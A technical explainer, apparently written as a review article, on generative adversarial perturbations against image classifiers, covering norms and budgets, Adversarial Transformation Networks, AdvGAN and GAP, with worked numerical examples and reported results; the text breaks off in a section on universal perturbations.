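# Generative Adversarial Perturbations: Networks That Produce Adversarial Noise, and the Limits Placed on Its Size

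## Adversarial noise and the idea of training a network to produce it

Generative adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image that one neural network produces to make another err. An attacker first trains the producing network, called a perturbation generator, on many images. The generator then outputs the noise for a new image in a single pass, whereas earlier methods ran a separate search for every image. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) gave the approach its name. Its method, GAP, scales the generator's output so that the noise never exceeds a chosen size.

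### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Adversarial attacks usually target an image classifier, which takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The image $x$ is a list of numbers from 0 to 255 that give the brightness of each colour channel at each pixel, $y$ is the correct label, and $f(x)$ is the list of scores. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower a loss $L(f(x), y)$, which is large when the correct class gets a low score.

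Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reversed this procedure by keeping the weights fixed and searching for a change to the image that raised the network's prediction error. They found that a hardly perceptible change could make the network misclassify the picture. Researchers call the altered image $x'$ an adversarial example and the difference $\delta = x' - x$ an adversarial perturbation. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the classifier GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after faint noise is added. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) observes that a wrong answer on $x'$ would be trivial if $x'$ did not resemble $x$, so researchers need a numerical measure of the resemblance.

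### Norms and the budget

Two norms are common in the literature for measuring the size of a perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If an attacker changes the three pixels of a grey image from 120, 200 and 45 to 123, 196 and 57, the perturbation is (3, −4, 12). Its L-infinity norm is 12, and its L2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. The perturbation (10, −10, 10) is smaller by the L-infinity norm, which is 10, but larger by the L2 norm, which is √300, or about 17.3.

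The budget, written ε, is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. An L-infinity budget of 10 allows the perturbation (10, −10, 10) but not (3, −4, 12), while an L2 budget of 15 allows the second but not the first. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every value by 10 gives an L-infinity norm of 10 but an L2 norm of about 3,880. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) set budgets of 10 in L-infinity and 2,000 in L2 for ImageNet photographs. Spread evenly over an image of that size, the L2 budget allows a change of about 5 to every value. It also allows changing 400 values by 100 each and leaving the rest alone, which would exceed the L-infinity budget.

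Papers also state budgets in different units, because many rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses both scales in one sentence, with a bound of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The MNIST bound is about 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, so it is much larger than the CIFAR-10 bound.

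### Attacks that start afresh for each image

With a norm and a budget, the attacker's problem becomes a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,255]^n$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the image and $p$ is the order of the norm, 2 or infinity. The attacker wants the change that increases the classifier's loss the most while staying within the budget and leaving a valid image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats attack and defence as a single problem in which the attacker maximises the loss over $\delta$ and the defender chooses the classifier's weights to make that maximum as low as possible.

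*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) starts from a different version of the problem, which is to find the smallest change that flips the label. This version requires the label to flip and lets the change be as large as necessary, whereas a budget limits the size of the change without guaranteeing that the label flips.

The cheapest attack under an L-infinity budget is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. Backpropagation, the procedure that ordinarily tells a network how to adjust its weights, can equally well compute how the loss responds to each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the sign of each response and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

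$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

If the gradient at the three pixels is (0.2, −0.7, 0.01) and the budget is 10, the perturbation is (10, −10, 10). The third pixel hardly affects the loss but still changes by 10, because changing it less would not make the perturbation any smaller under this norm.

Goodfellow and colleagues also propose an explanation for why such a faint change can work. Suppose a unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. Extending this argument to deep networks relies on the hypothesis that they behave largely linearly, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues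 (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that later work has proposed other explanations.

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss over the whole distance. Iterated attacks take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. If a step carries the image outside the budget, the method projects it back to the nearest permitted point, which under an L-infinity budget means clipping the change in each pixel value to ±ε. The best-known version, projected gradient descent (PGD), often begins from a random point inside the budget, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Every step requires a forward pass and a backward pass through the attacked model. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark, Wang, Ge and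 colleagues (2026) run iterated attacks for 10 steps when any wrong answer counts as success and for 300 when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

### Training a generator instead

All of these methods discard their work. For a new image, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, the attacker must solve the optimisation again from scratch, with full knowledge of the model. The change of idea behind perturbation generators is to optimise something that the attacker can keep. Let $G$ be a second network with weights θ that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. The unknowns are now those weights, and the maximisation runs over the average of many images:

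$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(x+G_\theta(x)),\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert G_\theta(x)\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } x$$

In each training step, the generator receives a batch of images and outputs a perturbation for each. The attacker adds each perturbation to its image, runs the results through the classifier and computes the loss. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the classifier and the pixels to the generator, but only the generator's weights change. Baluja and Fischer describe the classifier as frozen, and *NAG* (2017), short for "Network for Adversary Generation", also keeps it fixed. Baluja and Fischer's training does not need correct labels, since it works from the classifier's own outputs.

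The attacker needs access to the classifier's internals only while training the generator, a setting Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox". After that, perturbing a new image takes one forward pass through the generator and no gradient computation. Researchers have since applied the idea beyond images. *GENADA* (2026) trains generators of this kind against time-series classifiers.

Baluja and Fischer took their approach from artistic style transfer. Early programs repainted a photograph in a painter's style by gradient descent on its pixels, and later ones used a network trained to give roughly the same result in one pass. A trained generator likewise saves computation on each image, but the attacker must train it first. Baluja and Fischer claim that a trained generator is faster even than FGSM, provided it is roughly no larger than the classifier it attacks.

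This training does not change the attacked model. Papers call these test-time attacks, meaning that the classifier is already trained and the attacker alters only its inputs. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the examples the classifier learns from. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as evasion and poisoning.

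The word "unbounded" has two uses. Some writers apply it to the generator's raw output, before any step limits its size. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), which uses a generator to train more robust classifiers, the raw output is unbounded, and the next operation clips each value to between −ε and ε. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a generator called Cross-Domain Attack as producing an unbounded perturbation, which a projection then bounds. In both systems, the noise added to the image stays within the budget.

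Elsewhere, "unbounded" means that a method has no fixed limit. Poursaeed and colleagues criticized Baluja and Fischer's networks for this, because their training discourages large changes without ruling them out. GAP is a bounded method. Its generator can output numbers of any size, but GAP scales the noise to fit a fixed limit before adding it to the image.

### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the class that the network should output and, instead of the maximisation above, looks for the $\delta$ that minimises the loss for that class.

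Perturbations also differ in whether they depend on the image. An image-dependent perturbation is made for one picture, while a universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that changes the classifier's answer on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced the term, require a pattern within the budget that changes the predicted label of a randomly drawn natural image with at least a set probability. A generator can produce either kind, depending on its input. Given an image, it outputs noise for that image. Poursaeed and colleagues obtain a universal perturbation by giving the generator one fixed random pattern instead of a photograph. Since either kind may be targeted or untargeted, they count four types of attack.

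Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, while in a black-box attack the attacker has at most the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker works from the model's numerical scores, its predicted label alone, or a different model. In the last kind, called a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the noise against a surrogate model they hold and then uses it on the victim model, which they may never have queried. Transferability is the degree to which noise made against the surrogate also fools the victim. For a generator, the surrogate is the frozen classifier in the training loop, and the victim may be that same classifier or one not used in training.

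### Counting successes

Papers report the success of an attack in at least three ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. Suppose a classifier labels 76 of 100 images correctly before an attack. The attacker's target class is "bus", which is neither the correct label nor the original prediction for any of the images. The attack changes the predicted label of 60 of the 76 correctly labeled images and 10 of the other 24. Two of those 10 are now labeled correctly, and 30 of the 100 images are now labeled "bus".

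| Measure | An image counts if | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio | its predicted label changes | 70% |
| Misclassification rate | its predicted label after the attack is wrong | 82% |
| Targeted success rate | its predicted label after the attack is the chosen class | 30% |

The misclassification rate includes 22 mistakes that the classifier made without the attack. The fooling ratio excludes errors that the attack left unchanged, but it counts as successes the two images that the attack accidentally corrected. For the 76 images that the classifier originally got right, both measures are 60 out of 76, or 79%. Poursaeed and colleagues note that accuracy and fooling ratio are highly correlated for a classifier that is accurate on natural images.

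The name of a metric gives little indication of what it measures. Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the misclassification rate, whereas Xiao and colleagues use the term in work that focuses on targeted attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues call the targeted figure "top-1 target accuracy". The reported rate also depends on which images are counted. Baluja and Fischer leave out images that the classifier already assigned to the target class, since they require no change.

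## Generators that are only penalised for large changes

The first image generators of this kind, by Baluja and Fischer in 2017 and Xiao and colleagues in 2018, controlled the size of the noise with a soft penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the size of the change. This discourages large perturbations but does not prevent them. A hard bound is an operation on the generator's output that keeps every perturbation within the budget, whatever the network has learned.

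### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer call their generator an Adversarial Transformation Network, or ATN. It takes an image $x$ and returns an altered image $g(x)$, which the classifier $f$ should assign to a target class $t$. Training looks for the generator weights θ that minimise

$$\sum_{x}\; \beta\, L_X\big(g_\theta(x),\, x\big) \;+\; L_Y\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\, f(x)\big)$$

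The first term, $L_X$, measures how far the altered image is from the original. Ideally it would match human perception, but Baluja and Fischer use the L2 distance. The second term, $L_Y$, measures how far the classifier's output on the altered image is from the output the attacker wants. The loss needs both terms because the network would learn to copy its input without $L_Y$, and nothing would keep the picture recognisable without $L_X$. The weight β sets the balance between them, with a larger β penalising changes to the image more heavily.

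The attacker must also decide what output to ask for. The obvious choice is a probability of 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. Baluja and Fischer instead ask for something closer to the classifier's original answer, which they compute with a reranking function:

$$r_\alpha(y, t)_k = \text{norm}\begin{cases}\alpha \cdot \max y & \text{if } k = t\\ y_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

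Here $y$ is the classifier's list of probabilities for the original image, and "norm" rescales the new list so that it adds up to 1. They set α to 1.5. Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten digit a probability of 0.80 of being a 3, 0.15 of being an 8 and 0.05 of being a 7, and the target is 7. The entry for 7 becomes 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.2. Dividing by the new total of 2.15 gives a desired output of 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. The 7 now ranks first, and the 3 still ranks above the 8.

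In Baluja and Fischer's example, a classifier ranks the ten digits for an image of a 3 in the order 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 7, 6, 2. The ATN for 7 should change that order to 7, 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 6, 2. They reason that an image needs less alteration if only one class has to move in the ranking. Because the target is built into the loss, each ATN serves a single target class, and Wiyatno and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants several targets must train several networks.

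### Two forms of ATN, and what tanh limits

Baluja and Fischer built ATNs in two forms. A perturbation ATN computes a change $\mathcal{G}(x)$ and adds it to the image:

$$g(x) = \tanh\big(x + \mathcal{G}(x)\big)$$

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An adversarial autoencoding ATN regenerates the whole image in this way, but the loss $L_Y$ pushes the reproduction towards the target class.

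Either way, the last operation is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values the classifier takes as input. The result is therefore always a valid image, but it can be very different from the original. For example, if a nearly black pixel has the value −0.9 and $\mathcal{G}$ outputs 3 for it, the new value is tanh(−0.9 + 3), or about 0.97, which is nearly white. The pixel has changed by 1.87 on a scale 2 units long, or about 238 on the 0 to 255 scale.

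Taken as written, the formula changes an image even when $\mathcal{G}$ outputs zero. A bright pixel of 0.9 becomes tanh(0.9), about 0.72, a shift of about 23 levels out of 255. $\mathcal{G}$ would have to output about 0.57 to keep the pixel at 0.9, and only the penalty $L_X$ trains the network to do this.

### The trade-off on handwritten digits

Baluja and Fischer first attacked a classifier of MNIST digits that was 98.6% accurate on clean images. They used the redrawing form and trained one network for each combination of three generator architectures, three values of β and ten target digits, 90 in all. The table gives the targeted success rate, averaged over the ten targets.

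| Generator architecture | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional layers, then a fully connected layer | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional layers, then deconvolutional layers | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

(In a fully connected layer every output depends on every input, a convolutional layer works on small neighbourhoods of pixels, and a deconvolutional layer enlarges a coarse internal map towards full image size.)

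Lowering β by a factor of ten raised success by 25 to 27 percentage points for every architecture, but the digits looked less like the originals. At the highest β, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the network could alter so that the classifier labelled it a 1. At the two lower values, they did find such examples.

The reranking mostly worked as intended, with the classifier's original answer ranked second in 91.7% to 97.5% of successful attacks. The networks left the empty background unchanged, darkened patches of the lighter strokes and often strengthened vertical lines, most noticeably when the target was a 1. Giving the generator the classifier's internal activations as extra input made little difference to how often attacks succeeded.

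Baluja and Fischer show samples at each β but report no norms, so the size of the perturbation that produced the 95.9% is unknown. It cannot be inferred from the weight β, because the same β can lead to different sizes with different generators.

In one experiment, they passed each of 1,000 digits through all ten ATNs in turn, with each network receiving the previous one's output. All ten fooled the classifier on 741 of the images, compared with 283 when every ATN started from the clean original. Each pass faded the underlying digit, which made the next network's task easier. By the ninth pass most of the images were severely degraded and usually unrecognisable. Each network's penalty measures the distance from its own input, so ten modest changes can add up to a large one without any network receiving a large penalty. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, report similar growth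 when an attacker applies Xiao and colleagues' generator repeatedly.

The attacks also transferred poorly to classifiers not used in training. An ATN that succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own classifier succeeded on between 7.7% and 28.9% against four others. One of those four differed from the training classifier only in its random starting weights, yet the rate against it was 15.7%. Baluja and Fischer then trained a generator against three classifiers at once, with the same β of 0.005. Success on the two classifiers left out of training rose to 34.7% and 64.1%. Doubling β to 0.010 gave slightly higher rates, 37.9% and 70.2%, so a weaker penalty did not improve transfer in this test.

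### Photographs and the soccer-ball ghost

For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, a Google classifier whose 19.9% error rate was among the best of its time. They trained 20 ATNs, one for each combination of five generators and four target classes. They trained each ATN on 128,000 images, about a tenth of the training set, and tested it on 1,000 validation images. Training took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier.

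| Generator | Parameters | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation form, built on the classifier's first layers | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation form, fully connected output | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Redrawing form, built on the classifier's first layers | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
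| Redrawing form, enlarging by interpolation | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Redrawing form, enlarging by deconvolution | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

The zeros in the volcano column are the strangest result, because Baluja and Fischer had chosen the learning rate, α and β in trial runs that targeted only volcano. They do not explain why the perturbation networks failed on that class. All 20 networks used β = 0.01, and with that setting the same small architecture reached 88.1% for volcano when it redrew the image but 0.2% when it added a perturbation.

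The perturbation networks preserved most of the photograph and concentrated their changes in a small region along an edge or in a corner. An L2 penalty allows this. In a 299 by 299 pixel image, changing a 30 by 30 corner by 100 in every colour channel incurs about the same L2 penalty as changing every value in the image by 10. Baluja and Fischer suggest that the networks change corners because doing so disturbs the classifier's other leading answers less, which keeps $L_Y$ low.

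When its target was the soccer ball, the large fully connected network drew a recognisable part of a ball in the lower left of every image shown in the paper, in nearly the same place and form each time. Some of these images fooled the classifier, but not all. Baluja and Fischer attribute this "ghost" to the generator's last layer, which has separate weights for every pixel and colour channel and can therefore fix what appears at each position. Both perturbation networks had learned largely to ignore the photograph and add one pattern to everything. This is close to a universal perturbation, although neither network was trained to produce one.

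The redrawing networks spread their changes more widely and adapted them to each picture. One darkened the lines on the tarmac beneath a space shuttle, and the classifier labelled the image "zebra". A few orange dots on a dog's face made the classifier label another image "volcano". These networks also blurred fine detail, because their internal layers shrink the image and cannot restore every edge exactly. The distance penalty is therefore already high around edges, and the networks put much of the adversarial signal there, where it adds little to the total. Deconvolution left checkerboard patterns, while the network that used interpolation avoided them but made its pictures too smooth.

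*Learning to Attack* (Baluja and Fischer, 2018), the conference version of the work, presents the ATN as evidence that one network can learn to attack another that is already trained. The success rates support that claim, but they give much less information about whether the attacks were small.

### AdvGAN and its discriminator

Xiao and colleagues presented AdvGAN at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2018. AdvGAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between these two networks, not to fooling a classifier. AdvGAN adds the classifier as a third network.

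The generator $G$ receives an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The sum $x + G(x)$ then goes to the discriminator $D$ and to the frozen classifier $f$. The full loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}$$

The letters have changed their roles. In AdvGAN, α weights the discriminator's part, while β still weights the penalty on size.

The fooling loss, $L_{adv}$, pushes the classifier's prediction towards the target class. In its general form, it is the classifier's ordinary training loss with the target $t$ in place of the correct label. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used the highest score of any other class minus the target's score. If the target scores 4 and the highest other class scores 9, the loss is 5. Once the target has the highest score, the loss is zero and this term has no further effect on that image.

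The discriminator's part is

$$L_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

where $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real. Training raises this quantity by adjusting the discriminator and lowers it by adjusting the generator. If the discriminator gives a perturbed image a probability of 0.1, the second term is about −0.11 for that image. If it gives 0.9, the term is about −2.30. The generator therefore does better when its images pass for real. This part of the loss pushes perturbed images towards looking like members of their original class, but it does not compare a perturbed image with the particular photograph it came from.

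The hinge loss makes that comparison:

$$L_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\; \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c\big)$$

The user chooses a threshold $c$. A perturbation with an L2 norm of $c$ or less is not penalised, and beyond $c$ the penalty rises by one for each additional unit of norm. The ATN penalty, in contrast, applies to every change, however small. Xiao and colleagues say the hinge term also makes GAN training more stable.

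Xiao and colleagues compared three losses on MNIST to see what the terms contributed. A plain L2 penalty plus the fooling loss, which they describe as similar to Baluja and Fischer's objective, succeeded 86.2% of the time. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. The last improvement is surprising, because the discriminator places another requirement on the generator. The first loss is only a rough stand-in for an ATN, since it lacks the reranking function. Xiao and colleagues also wrote it without an adjustable weight on the norm, so part of the gap between 86.2% and 91.1% could reflect the weight instead of the shape of the penalty.

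All three figures were for perturbations under an L-infinity bound of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. The loss does not enforce this bound, because the hinge term limits the L2 norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4. If $c$ were 8.4, the generator could turn 70 black pixels white without penalty, because the L2 norm would be about 8.37. The L-infinity norm of that perturbation would be 1, more than three times the bound. Keeping the results within 0.3 requires an additional step, such as clipping, which Xiao and colleagues do not describe.

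Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) report in *AdvGAN++* that AdvGAN's attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, succeeded 94.7% of the time against ResNet-32 and 99.3% against a Wide ResNet. For MNIST they give 97.9%, slightly below the 98.3% in Xiao and colleagues' own comparison. Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 100 photographs with a random wrong target for each, under an L-infinity bound of 0.01. Every attack succeeded, and people asked to pick the more realistic picture from each pair of original and altered photographs did little better than chance. With only 100 photographs, a true success rate of 99% would still produce a perfect result about 37% of the time.

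AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds to produce 1,000 adversarial examples, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. AdvGAN's time excludes training its generator.

### Attacking a model through a copy

Training a generator this way requires gradients from the classifier. For a black-box model, Xiao and colleagues used distillation, training a copy to reproduce the model's outputs, and trained the generator against the copy. The copy's training images did not overlap with the black-box model's training data.

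Attacks that relied on a copy trained once on clean images worked badly. Their success rates ranged from 30.7% to 87.3% against the three MNIST classifiers, and were 10.3% and 13.3% against the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The copy was trained to match the original classifier on clean images, which does not guarantee that it matches on perturbed ones.

Xiao and colleagues therefore alternated between updating the generator against the current copy and retraining the copy on the black-box model's outputs for the new perturbed images. The success rate rose to between 90.1% and 94.0% on MNIST and to 78.5% and 81.8% on CIFAR-10. This procedure queries the black-box model during training, so its success is not the same as transfer to a model the attacker has never queried.

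### Why an average cannot protect a single image

Both methods penalise an average over the training images, and an average can be small even if one perturbation is very large. Suppose AdvGAN's hinge loss, with $c = 10$, is computed on 100 images. If 99 perturbations have a norm of 9 and one has a norm of 60, the 99 contribute nothing and the last contributes 50, so the average loss is 50/100 = 0.5. The average would also be 0.5 if all 100 perturbations had a norm of 10.5.

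Whether training settles on the oversized perturbation depends on whether it lowers the fooling loss by more than it raises the penalty. Suppose that raising the norm from 10 to 60 on the difficult image lowers its fooling loss from 8 to 0. The penalty rises by 50β, so the total loss falls whenever β is below 0.16. In general, the loss favours a larger perturbation, even one above the threshold, wherever an additional unit of norm lowers the fooling loss by more than β.

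If the penalty weight β exceeds the steepest rate at which the fooling loss can fall, going over $c$ never lowers the total loss on any single image. An ideal generator that treated each image separately and reached the minimum of its loss would therefore stay within $c$. A real generator uses the same weights for every image, so an adjustment that helps many of them may enlarge the perturbation on a few, and training usually stops short of the minimum. Even a generator that stayed within $c$ on every training image might still exceed it on a new photograph, because the penalty acts only during training.

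Squaring the excess would penalise large violations more heavily. In the example above, the average penalty would then be 25 for the single outlier and 0.25 for the 100 small excesses. The outlier would become less likely but would remain possible.

A better argument for soft penalties is that images differ in how hard they are to attack. A network trained with a penalty can make a tiny change to an easy image and a larger one to a hard image. This suits the problem Baluja and Fischer started from, which was to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. Choosing β amounts to choosing how much change to allow on average, and the MNIST table shows that β has a strong and predictable effect. An attacker who cares about total distortion across many images may reasonably prefer a penalty to a fixed limit on each image.

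The attacker can also check the generator's output. Baluja and Fischer propose such a check for a different purpose, training classifiers on ATN examples. They would keep an altered image only if it fools the classifier and its distance from the original is below a threshold. The images that pass satisfy the limit set by the threshold. The rest leave the attacker with no usable adversarial image, so an accurate success rate must count them as failures.

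Comparing attacks is harder. A success rate at β = 0.005 cannot be compared with one at an L-infinity budget of 10, and two generators behaved very differently at the same β in the volcano results. Poursaeed and colleagues criticised ATNs for this lack of a fixed norm when they introduced GAP, but penalties remained in use. In 2019, Mangla and colleagues modified AdvGAN so that the generator starts from the classifier's internal features instead of the image, and reported success rates of 97.2% and 99.92% on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their definition of the problem requires every perturbation to have a norm below ε, but the only term limiting perturbation size in their training loss is an average L2 distance.

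## GAP: a generator whose output is scaled to a fixed limit

Poursaeed and colleagues published GAP at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2018 to address two problems they saw in ATNs. They thought the lack of a fixed bound might make the noise detectable during an attack. ATNs also cover only one of the four types of attack, targeted and image-dependent. GAP puts a hard bound on the noise with a single multiplication, and the same design covers all four types if the attacker changes the input and the loss.

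### From input to perturbed image

A GAP generator takes in an array of numbers the size of an image. For image-dependent noise, the array is the image itself. For a universal perturbation, it is a pattern of random values between 0 and 1, which the attacker draws once and uses throughout training.

Poursaeed and colleagues tried two existing generator architectures for turning one image into another. Both shrink the input to a coarse internal map and then enlarge it again. U-Net adds skip connections, which carry fine detail directly from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. The ResNet generator, which comes from style transfer, has a chain of residual blocks in the middle, each of which adds a correction to its input. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments, although they used U-Net for universal perturbations under an L2 budget.

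If $z$ is the input and $G(z)$ is the raw output, the classifier receives the image

$$\hat{x} = \text{clip}\left(x + \min\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert G(z)\rVert_p}\right) G(z)\right)$$

Suppose the raw output at three pixels is (30, −40, 120) and the L-infinity limit is 10. The norm is 120, so the multiplier is 10/120 and the noise becomes about (2.5, −3.3, 10). Under an L2 limit of 15, the norm is 130, so the multiplier is 15/130 and the noise becomes about (3.5, −4.6, 13.8). In each case, all three values shrink by the same factor, so the pattern keeps its proportions.

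Clipping keeps each pixel between 0 and 255, so a pixel of 250 that should rise by 10 stops at 255 and changes by only 5. Since the original value was already valid, clipping can reduce a change but never enlarge it, and the perturbation stays within the budget. Clipping also slightly weakens a universal pattern in very bright and very dark areas. Poursaeed and colleagues call this effect minor at these budgets.

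The frozen classifier then scores $\hat{x}$, and backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss through the clipping and the multiplication to the generator's weights. Once the raw output exceeds the budget, doubling it halves the multiplier and leaves the scaled noise unchanged, so the generator can lower its loss only by finding a better pattern. With a soft penalty, it could also lower the fooling loss by making the noise larger.

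When the input is a fixed random pattern, the generator outputs the same noise every time. After training, the attacker can store that noise and discard the generator, since attacking a new photograph only requires adding the noise to it. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that changing the input pattern gives a diverse set of universal perturbations. But they train the generator on a single pattern, so the same trained weights may not turn a different pattern into an effective attack.

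For image-dependent attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues also considered a generator that outputs the whole altered image, like Baluja and Fischer's redrawing networks, but chose to output the noise instead. They report in the preprint that this gave better results, and in the conference version they justify it by the better control it gives over the size of the perturbation. Baluja and Fischer's redrawing networks had been the more reliable form on ImageNet, but they had no norm limit.

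### A cap on the norm

Poursaeed and colleagues' formula only caps the norm of the generator's output, though they write that they scale the output "to have a fixed norm". If the raw output is (3, −4, 5) and the L-infinity budget is 10, the multiplier is 1 and the noise stays at (3, −4, 5). A fixed norm would require doubling it to (6, −8, 10). So "L-infinity = 10" in their results means at most 10, if the experiments followed the formula.

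In practice the two rules probably give similar noise. The loss rewards fooling the classifier but not keeping the noise small, so training is unlikely to produce noise below the limit. Poursaeed and colleagues observe that their L-infinity universal perturbations change each pixel by the maximum permitted amount. GAP therefore lacks the advantage of a soft penalty, which can train a network to make smaller changes to images that are easy to attack.

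Both rules strictly limit the size of the noise. A badly trained GAP generator therefore produces ineffective noise, but it cannot make a large change to the image, as a badly trained ATN can.

### The fooling losses

All three of GAP's losses use cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. For a chosen class $c$, the cross-entropy is $H_c = -\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier assigns to $c$ for the perturbed image. $H_c$ is near zero when the classifier is confident in $c$ and grows as $p_c$ falls.

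| Loss | Formula to minimise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, correct label $y$ | $-\log H_y$ | Lowers the probability of the correct class |
| Untargeted, least likely class $m$ | $\log H_m$ | Raises the class that scored lowest on the clean image |
| Targeted, chosen class $t$ | $\log H_t$ | Raises the attacker's class |

The least-likely-class loss uses the method of a targeted attack for an untargeted one. The target class can differ from image to image, and any change of label counts as a success. Poursaeed and colleagues found the two untargeted losses about equally effective.

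*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* uses the outer logarithm because it worked well in experiments. Without it, an attacker who maximises $H_y$ gets a gradient of size $1 - p_y$ on the correct class's raw score. That is 0.10 for an image that the classifier still gets right with a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for one that already fools it, with a probability of 0.01. Training therefore focuses on images that already fool the classifier. The logarithm divides each gradient by $H_y$, which changes the sizes to about 0.95 and 0.21 and shifts the focus to images that the classifier still gets right. This holds if the attacker applies the logarithm to each image separately. Averaging the cross-entropy over a batch first would divide every gradient by the same number.

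In the targeted loss, the logarithm has the opposite effect. An image whose target probability is already 0.99 still receives a push of nearly 1, while one at 0.01 receives only 0.21. AdvGAN's fooling loss instead falls to zero once the target class leads.

GAP has no discriminator, so despite its name it is not a GAN. Like a GAN, it turns a random array into something the size of an image, but nothing in its training rewards output that looks like a real photograph. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss to the fooling loss and reported "sub-optimal results", without figures. Xiao and colleagues, however, had found that a discriminator made AdvGAN more successful on handwritten digits. The hard bound might have made a discriminator unnecessary in GAP, or the difference might come from the datasets. The published evidence is not enough to tell which.

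### Universal noise against the iterative method

Before GAP, the standard way to find a universal perturbation was the iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. It starts from a blank pattern and goes through the training images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that moves the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern and projects the result back within the size limit. It repeats this over the whole set until the share of fooled images passes a threshold. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images, ten per class, but a pattern built from 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones.

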